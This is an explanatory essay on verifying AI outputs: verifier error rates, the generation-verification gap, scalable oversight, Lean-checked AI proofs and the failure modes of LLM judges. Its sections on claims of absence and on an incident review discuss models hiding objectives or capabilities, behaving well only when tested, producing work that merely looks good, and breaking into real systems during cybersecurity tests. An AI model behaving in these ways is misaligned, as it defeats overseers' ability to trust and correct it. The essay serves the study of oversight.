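# Where verification of AI outputs breaks down, and what ensembles of checkers can and cannot repair

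## What it means to check an AI's output

When a language model writes a proof, a program or a summary of a medical record, a person or an automated system has to verify it, which means deciding whether it is right. Developers rely on verification to filter training data, reward a model during training, pick one answer from many drafts, and rank models. As models take on work that few people could do themselves, verification gets harder, and researchers increasingly hand it to other AI systems.

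The *generator* is the model whose outputs need checking. A *verifier*, or checker, is any person, program or model that judges whether an output is correct or acceptable. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of the verifier, for example from an answer key or a laboratory measurement. An *oracle verifier* is one that is always right. Hardly anyone has one in practice, but experimenters can imitate one with an answer key to find the upper limit on what better checking could achieve.

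### Kinds of verifier

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) treats a verifier as a function that takes a question and a response and returns a score. This definition is broad enough to cover things with little else in common.

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules. It comes close to an oracle, but the claim and its proof must both be written in Lean's formal language, and most of what people ask of a language model can't be expressed that way. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They take little time and computing power, but they miss errors that appear only on inputs their writer did not think of.

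For open-ended work there is usually no such program. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early case for using a language model instead, because human ratings were slow and expensive and the questions had no reference answers. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to assess another model's output, either by choosing the better of two answers or by scoring one answer alone. Comparing answers in pairs scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while single scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. A *reward model* does a similar job but is trained specifically to give outputs a numerical score. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers have since adopted LLM judges to compare models, filter synthetic data and provide reward in training. Saad-Falcon and colleagues class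 LLM judges and reward models as weak verifiers because their scores are noisy and they often pass wrong answers.

The remaining kind of checker is a person. Researchers often use human judgment as the standard for measuring the other kinds, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

### Two error rates, and why one figure hides them

A verifier can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. Its *true positive rate* is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A verifier that accepts everything scores 100% on both, so neither rate means much without the other.

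Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two in proportions that depend on how many of the outputs were correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing. Two LLM judges each assessed 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a content policy and 917 were acceptable. A third row, for a judge that accepts everything, is calculated from the same totals.

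| | Acceptable responses accepted (of 917) | Violations let through (of 83) | Right verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 784 | 20 | 847 |
| Judge B | 848 | 36 | 895 |
| Accepts everything | 917 | 83 | 917 |

Ranked by accuracy, the useless judge wins, and Judge B beats Judge A while missing nearly twice as many violations.

Collot and colleagues recommend the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, a statistic called Youden's J. Their reason is a short piece of algebra. If a share *x* of a model's responses is acceptable, the judge will on average pass a share

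*y* = TPR · *x* + FPR · (1 − *x*).

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by J, which is (TPR − FPR). If the true difference is ten points, it measures about six with Judge A, whose J is 0.61, about five with Judge B, and zero with the rubber stamp.

That makes J a sensible choice for comparing models. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust an answer the verifier has accepted, because that also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the verifier accepts 810 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. If the generator gets only 100 right, the same verifier accepts 90 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. Generators are usually wrong on hard questions, so a false positive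 rate that looks tolerable on easy questions can mean that most of the accepted answers to hard ones are wrong.

Papers differ in what they count as a "positive", so rates with the same name may not be comparable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the rates as defined above and calls the true positive rate "sensitivity". Authors who study bug-finding or content moderation often count a detected fault as the "positive", as Collot and colleagues do, so their "false positives" are good outputs wrongly rejected.

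### Why checking is often easier than producing

A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors becomes practically impossible, while multiplying them is still trivial. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that internet security depends on such asymmetries.

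NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

NP is also a biased sample for studying checking in general, because a problem belongs to the class only if its solutions are easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

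*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers an explanation for part of the pattern. A generator needs only one correct answer, which is easier to find when many exist, while a verifier must judge any answer it receives, including borderline ones. For example, it is easy to produce two networks with different structures by drawing one with more links than the other. It may be much harder to tell whether two large networks with equal numbers of links have the same structure. Reversing factorisation gives another example. Multiplying two large primes immediately produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but there is no known quick way to confirm that property from the number alone.

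In examples like these, the checker can ask for the two primes along with the number, and send back anything that comes without evidence she can follow. This helps less when the claim is that something is absent. A reviewer can confirm a bug once somebody points to it, but if a program has no bugs, there is nothing to point to. Wei observes that preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests also makes every later attempt easy to check, although someone has to do that work first.

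Checking an answer is often easier for language models than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. Every model could tell the true statement from a false one before it could produce the fact unprompted. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a wider gap for Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Models trained to tell valid routes from invalid ones did so accurately but could not generate a single valid route.

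A model can be better at checking answers than at producing them and still be bad at checking. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote their training sentences to give a new answer, the models switched to producing the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. If a user asked such a model to check an outdated claim, it would say the claim was correct.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models grade their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step, and found that they graded steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. But a model that approved every step would agree with the human annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. The result therefore shows only that the models graded better than they would have by approving everything.

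A model that gets better at producing answers does not necessarily get better at checking them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not bring a matching improvement in its judgement of those answers, while training it only to judge them did improve the answers it produced.

### The generation-verification gap

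A generator sampled many times will often hit on the right answer at some point, and the trouble is then to pick it out. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, whose system Weaver combines several weak verifiers, measure that trouble with two numbers. *Pass@K* is the share of questions for which at least one of *K* sampled answers is correct. The *success rate* is the share for which the verifier selects a correct one. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference:

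gap = Pass@K − success rate.

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions several times each. For 90 of them, at least one sample is correct, and the verifier picks a correct one for 70. An oracle verifier would pick a correct one for all 90, so the gap is 20 percentage points. No selector could get the other ten questions right, because none of their samples are correct.

The gap depends on both the generator and the verifier. If the generator never finds a correct answer, the gap is zero, however poor the verifier. Drawing more samples raises Pass@K and can widen the gap even if the verifier stays the same. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this effect because ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time, and picking it out is then the same task as answering the question.

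*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the improvement in accuracy from filtering a model's answers through a verifier. In its example, three of five answers are correct (60%). The verifier keeps three answers, two of which are correct (66.7%), so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. A large gap is desirable under this definition, whereas for Saad-Falcon and colleagues it means that the model produces correct answers that are not selected.

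### Scalable oversight and the missing answer key

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a system that may be more capable than it is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which focused on how to train systems with limited human supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) moved the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It proposed studying the problem on tasks that specialists can do and unaided non-specialists cannot, a design called sandwiching. Proposed methods include giving the overseer more computing power and having strong systems debate each other in front of it. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol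 in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies the lack of verification of AI overseers as a core gap in the field.

Every quantity defined so far, including the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the success rate, can be computed only if someone knows which outputs were correct. This is easy for school mathematics, but there the answer key could be used instead of the verifier. A verifier matters most where no answer key exists, and there its error rates are unknown.

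Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, calls this a measurement regress and illustrates it with a small pilot. A panel of three Anthropic models voted on whether the reference solutions to Python exercises contained bugs. With the same models and prompt, it flagged 5% of the solutions from one collection, HumanEval, and 41.7% of those from another, MBPP. If all the reference solutions were correct, the panel's false-alarm rate would be about eight times as high on MBPP. But some of the flagged MBPP solutions were defective in ways that the accompanying tests had missed, which shows that faulty ground truth can make a verifier look worse than it is. It is hard to say how many were defective, because Kadaboina was the only person to adjudicate them, the two samples held 40 and 60 exercises, and the prompt had been tuned on overlapping problems.

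The reference labels used to test a checker can make it look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts had scored only 15 of 54 code-quality test items, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's outputs as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

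*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, statistical methods cannot measure a model's calibration without true labels. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The proof compares two hypothetical situations with identical questions, answers and confidence levels, where the confidence is justified in one and badly misplaced in the other. An evaluator without true labels sees the same data in both and must return the same estimate, so it is badly wrong in at least one. A judge that knows the subject will often do much better than this worst case, but showing that it does requires outside evidence.

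A few true labels help, though less than one might hope. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) first considered a judge that is weaker than the models it ranks. Suppose every question is yes-or-no, and the better models get right everything the judge gets right and more. They then disagree with the judge only where the judge is wrong, and lose a point each time, so the ranking is exactly reversed. The reversal is less exact in practice, but when they used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the broad knowledge test MMLU, to rank ten leading models, the order was still badly scrambled.

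The standard way to correct a biased AI judge is to let it score everything, compare a small sample of its verdicts with the truth, and subtract the bias this reveals. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, 500 true labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most 1,000 true labels. This limit covers every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box. In their experiments, judge verdicts rarely cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, and did so only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones. The limit no longer applies when the judge is right more often than the model it evaluates, which can happen on tasks where checking an answer is substantially easier than producing it.

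## Which claims can be checked and which cannot

An answer key can be missing for several reasons. The check may cost too much, or its result may come too late to be useful. People may disagree about what a good answer would be, or the only convincing test may be dangerous. The claim may also be that something is absent, which no single observation can confirm. One claim can face most of these obstacles at once. For example, to show that a drug has no serious effects over twenty years, researchers would have to give it to many people and wait. Separating the obstacles is still useful, because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

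### Cost, delay, unclear criteria and danger

Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked a mathematician to look at it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the mathematician's account. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the only obstacle here was a lack of computing resources.

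More computing power does not help when checking a claim requires waiting. If a manufacturer claims that its new concrete will last for a century, the test is obvious, but nobody can finish it before deciding whether to build the bridge. Engineers instead expose samples to heat, salt and repeated freezing, and infer the long-term result from the short-term one. That inference also needs checking, and checking it directly would take a century too.

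For other claims, it is unclear what the test would be. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of writing a good document about a company's culture. Two managers could read the same draft carefully and still disagree about it. According to the note, such a document may eventually affect something measurable, such as profit. A checker could use that number, but it is noisy because so much else affects profit. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is one that has no clear criteria and that people also judge with systematic errors. Asking more people does not solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistake.

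The most informative test is sometimes too dangerous to run. Giving an untried drug to a patient shows directly whether it works but may kill the patient, so researchers might test it in a petri dish first, though the result may not carry over to people. The note argues that research on making AI more capable has better tests available than research on making it safe. A company can try an idea for a more capable model and measure benchmark scores or revenue. The direct test of a method for aligning a superintelligent system is to build the system and see whether a catastrophe follows. The safe substitute is to have human evaluators judge the research, but an AI trained to satisfy them may learn to produce work that only looks good.

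How far this argument applies depends on whether alignment research has useful tests between those extremes, which the note treats as the crux. Some tests of this kind exist. In one, researchers train a hidden objective into a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told the objective can discover it. This is safe and fairly direct, but it only shows how well auditors find the kinds of objectives researchers know how to plant.

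### Claims that something is absent

Even a million good transcripts cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, because it might behave well only while it is being tested, though a single bad transcript can refute the claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments have begun to ask for such claims without providing a way to check them. They reviewed 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other governance documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. These increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape control, while outside evaluators can usually observe only how the model behaves.

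Their central argument has the same form as Wang's proof about calibration. A model that conceals a property during every test leaves the same record as a model that never had the property, so nobody can tell the two apart by examining that record.

Behavioural tests cannot rule out a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but passing them can still be evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and testing exposes half of those. The other 50 pass along with the 900 harmless models, so the share of passing models with a hidden objective is about 5%, down from 10%. If testing exposes 95 of the 100, the share falls to about 0.6%. If it exposes none, the share stays at 10%. How much the share falls depends almost entirely on how often concealment fails, which nobody can measure for objectives that nobody has found.

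Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims that something is not happening inside a model. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some capability, or to put limits on its bias. For claims about hidden objectives and deception, they also want evidence from inside the model, though they do not think current methods for reading a model's internal workings are mature enough to settle these claims alone. They cite an experiment in which *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with error rates this low, most flagged responses will be honest if deception is rare enough. Running probes also requires access to the model's internals, which independent evaluators do not normally get.

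Developers also make claims of absence. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Four lines of argument support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how these particular models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But if a model could recognise tests and behave well in them, both the evidence from earlier models and the assessment of current ones would be weaker. The report lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

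Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The low-risk conclusion then depends mainly on another claim of absence, that the models lack the capability to cause a catastrophe, and a model could also hide what it is able to do. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but admits that they might be stronger than it believes.

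Such claims can be wrong simply because a search left out some of the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan had left out a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The claim that no comparable incident was missed is now much better supported, but it still depends on the first pass catching the relevant transcripts and on Claude recognising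 misconduct by Claude.

### Mathematics: does the proof follow?

Mathematics has a better checker, Lean, than any other field, so it shows how much can remain unchecked even under the best conditions. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) separate three questions that people tend to merge when they call a proof verified: whether each step follows from the ones before it, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians were asking, and whether the result matters.

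Lean can check only whether the steps of a proof follow. Its small core program, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects proofs. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal model, most on problems open for decades, with a Lean proof for each. Kallel and El Louadi report that the proofs skipped no steps and relied only on the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. OpenAI also included settings for rechecking everything with a second, independent kernel.

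Kernels are programs and can have bugs. Lean's creator reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them. The Lean project had to investigate flaws in the kernel twice in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that anything it accepts is consistent with standard set theory. Because a fault in Lean's compiler could still corrupt con-leche, its developers also translated it into the programming language Rust. A proof that passes both versions would be wrong only if two unrelated compilers had matching faults. There is rarely such a clear reason to expect the checkers in a panel to fail independently.

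When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone explicitly asked it to. The proof runs to 17 million lines, according to the references in *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs. Those references also list an audit of what the lines prove, which no kernel can provide.

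### Does the formal statement mean the intended question?

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Xena gives a plausible Lean version in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove it, which would alert its author to the mistake. Other mistakes make a statement easier to prove, and a successful proof doesn't reveal them.

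Such mistakes occur even in careful projects. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. One bound limits the density inside a ball of radius *r* to π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the same constant *c* was meant to work for every packing. The version that Flyspeck's leader had published switched the order of two quantifiers. This allowed *c* to change from one packing to the next, which made the claim weaker.

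To see how much people would have to read in order to catch errors like these, Kallel and El Louadi measured the files in OpenAI's August release:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Proofs that the kernel checks | 20.6 MB |
| Statements that people need to audit | 55.6 KB |
| Ratio of proofs to statements | 379 to 1 |
| Theorem statements | 38 |
| Definitions written specially for them | 218 |

A reader therefore needs to look at less than 0.3% of the material. But the 218 definitions make that share hard to read. Many people have already examined the definitions in Lean's standard library, whereas an auditor has to compare each new one with its usual meaning. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, comes with 40 definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and NP. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", so the recorded reviewer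 of these definitions was an AI.

One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was disputed. The conjecture says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the counterexample did not satisfy one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique. They also noticed that its text looked machine-generated and that the critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models who was right. Four weeks later, when Kallel and El Louadi wrote, the dispute was still unresolved, and they found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

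They also think that reading the statement would not settle this case, which is hard to reconcile with how Lean works. They say the disputed condition appears in the formal statement with its standard definition. Unless the kernel has a bug, Lean's acceptance shows that groups satisfying the condition exist. One of the other definitions could still be wrong, but those are in the 223 lines.

For contrast, they describe OpenAI's counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, from May 2026. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and the result soon entered the literature. They also related the argument to existing ideas, and one of them, Timothy Gowers, indicated that he would recommend it to a leading journal. Mathematicians usually settle whether a result matters through this kind of assessment, and formal checks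 do not contribute to it. Two cases from one company cannot show that human attention made the difference, since the problems were not the same.

Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that no machine could take over the reading. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone would first have to write the question formally, and that version would itself need checking against the original. They take the idea from the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. The argument shows that no check of meaning can offer a guarantee like a kernel's, but not that a human must make the final judgement. A language model can read a definition and say whether it looks right, as a mathematician can, but it is a weak verifier, and somebody would need to measure its error rate.

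Proving a statement can be evidence that its author wrote it correctly. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, a family of exceptional cases, and it considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A classification claims to list everything of a certain kind, so a careless error in the list would probably make it false and unprovable. A proof is weaker evidence when the claim needs only one example, because a loose definition makes an example easier to find.

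### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly one in eleven led to a published manuscript. Kallel and El Louadi had complained that the August release did not state how many problems the model was given, so outsiders could not estimate how often it succeeded.

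About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Lean had not checked the main result in all of them. Xena counts 290 theorems with accompanying code, and in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the claim about the conjecture itself. OpenAI never said that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

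The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but the withdrawals are weak evidence about the rest of the release. All three resulted from one error, since two of the manuscripts relied on a construction in the other. More than half of the collection had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have been in a manuscript without any.

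### A correct theorem with a different proof

A Lean proof can establish a theorem without checking the written proof it was meant to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the original proof would have wrongly concluded that it was valid.

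*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean cannot detect the substitution because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. A more capable AI makes the problem worse. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a system for grading written proofs, warns that a strong prover may prove the goal in its own way and miss a local error in the argument it was supposed to test.

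Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. For a different bound, the code uses a different formula and a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem, but to reuse the four-derivative lemma, they have to check the written proof themselves.

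They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. The result covers all possible texts, including deliberately ambiguous ones, so it does not rule out tools that work on most real papers. When they asked ChatGPT about the lemma, it identified the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes.

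### De Millo and Lipton's objection

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians give to theorems. They wrote that a theorem becomes reliable because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They thought nobody would do this with machine-checked proofs, because those proofs are long, mechanical and unreadable.

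The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of program, as Langley recalls in *We have proof automation now* (2026). Langley argues that once the statement is right, only the proof's existence matters, not its length, at least in theory. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) similarly argues that Lean does the line-by-line checking, so people can spend the time they save on judging whether the statement is faithful, the result significant and the proof insightful. Kallel and El Louadi's measurements support this argument as far as volume is concerned, since people have 55.6 KB to read instead of 20.6 MB.

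However, the reply omits a check on the theorem's statement that readers used to make unintentionally. A mathematician who worked through a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would often notice if the theorem's statement was odd. When the kernel checks the steps instead, this incidental check is lost, and the statement may go unchecked unless auditing it is somebody's job. Kallel and El Louadi suggest making that job a named and credited role.

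Having good reason to believe a theorem is also different from understanding why it is true. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman on the blog Proofs and Prompts, makes this distinction. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but regards that belief as an appeal to authority, and would not claim to know the results without studying the arguments. This part of De Millo and Lipton's objection is still valid, although it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an AI's answer is correct. For that purpose, an unread proof of a well-audited statement is better evidence than most readers could provide.

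### Who decides what can be checked?

Someone has to decide what kind of check a claim needs before anyone can check it. In mathematics, people usually decide this slowly and in advance. An AI agent that handles loans or complaints has to follow a regulator's rules, and each rule may contain several conditions that apply to every action the agent takes. Sorting these conditions by hand would take too long, so the obvious solution is to ask a language model which ones a program can check and which need judgement.

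In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can tell which claims a program can check and which need judgement. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the model sends the dates to an LLM judge, the firm pays for an unnecessary model call. Rhodes calls this wasteful mistake *under-claiming*. The dangerous mistake, *over-claiming*, is to leave materiality to a program. The program may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm will then certify compliance that nobody has assessed. The firm can see under-claiming on its bill, but over-claiming goes unnoticed because safety procedures pass on only the cases that the system has marked as needing judgement.

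Rhodes collected about 22,000 labels from four models on 832 conditions. On obvious cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappa scores of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On conditions from the EU AI Act and from the guidance of FINRA, an American financial regulator, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Vague rules cannot fully explain this, because individual models also changed their labels when a condition was reworded without changing its meaning. GPT-4o reversed its label on 44% of the borderline conditions after such a rewording, compared with 7% of the control conditions.

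Choosing the most cautious model does not help either. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models on regulatory text, over-claiming on only 1% of the conditions that needed judgement. But it over-claimed on 71% of such conditions in a set of rules for a working AI agent, more than any other model. All four leaned towards over-claiming on those rules. Rhodes suggests that such rules sound mechanical because they name data fields, such as one recording whether a customer's consent was logged.

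These percentages are less reliable than the agreement scores. A language model produced the reference labels for the real rules, and only 24 of the agent rules needed judgement, so 71% is 17 rules. The four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, over-claiming on 41% of the regulatory conditions and 92% of the agent rules. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them more accurate.

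Rhodes then tried accepting a condition as checkable only when all four models classified it that way. This was right 97% of the time on regulatory text, where the models erred in different directions, but 83% of the time on the agent rules, where they made the same mistake. Comparing a program's verdicts with those of a reference judge did not solve the problem, because a judge with the same blind spot will approve the same mistakes. Rhodes's final method uses the models' agreement only to select candidate conditions. A model then writes the program, and the system tests it by changing the records. The program has to rely on data that the agent cannot alter, respond to changes in relevant facts, and give the same verdict when only the wording changes. This rejects most of the conditions that the models had wrongly agreed on, but leaves fewer for programs to settle.

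## How a single AI verifier loses accuracy

An LLM judge's true positive and false positive rates depend on how hard the question is, which model wrote the answer and how capable the judge is. Rates measured on one set of answers can therefore be badly wrong for another.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of these matters. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Every model answered every problem 64 times. The verifiers then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A problem counted as hard if few of the models' answers to it were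 correct.

### Hard questions and unusual solutions

As problems got easier, verifiers accepted more of the correct answers. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend.

Case studies by Zhou and colleagues suggest why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution is likely to be wrong, so it rejects a correct answer because the two disagree. A wrong answer will usually disagree with the verifier's solution whether or not that solution is right, which may be why difficulty has less effect on whether verifiers catch wrong answers. A few case studies cannot show how often this happens.

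Even on easy problems, verifiers can reject correct work because it looks unfamiliar. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked open models to judge solutions to linear equations. Models that judged standard solutions accurately often failed on valid but unusual ones, wrongly rejecting 75.6–85.3% of them. A true positive rate measured on textbook-style answers may therefore greatly overstate how often a verifier accepts correct work from a generator that uses unusual steps.

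### Mistakes by stronger generators

The generator's ability mainly affected how verifiers judged wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models make their mistakes on harder problems, but that does not fully explain the gap, because Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, taking one wrong answer from each. In the examples they examined, weak generators tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones tended to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

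Software tests also miss a larger share of the errors made by stronger models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared programs by 17 models on the original HumanEval tests and on a more thorough set, HumanEval+. The original tests passed 1.5% of the Vicuna-7B programs that failed HumanEval+, and 31% of the GPT-4o programs that failed it. Tests check only how the code behaves, so persuasive writing cannot be the whole cause. A strong model's wrong programs probably fail only on unusual inputs, which a short list of tests is likely to leave out.

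The effect was easier to fix in reward models. Iyengar tested 19 of them with a fixed passing score, and 16 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They had given the larger model's answers higher scores in general, whether right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. But resetting the score requires labelled answers from the new generator, and the fix can't be used on test suites because they have no passing score.

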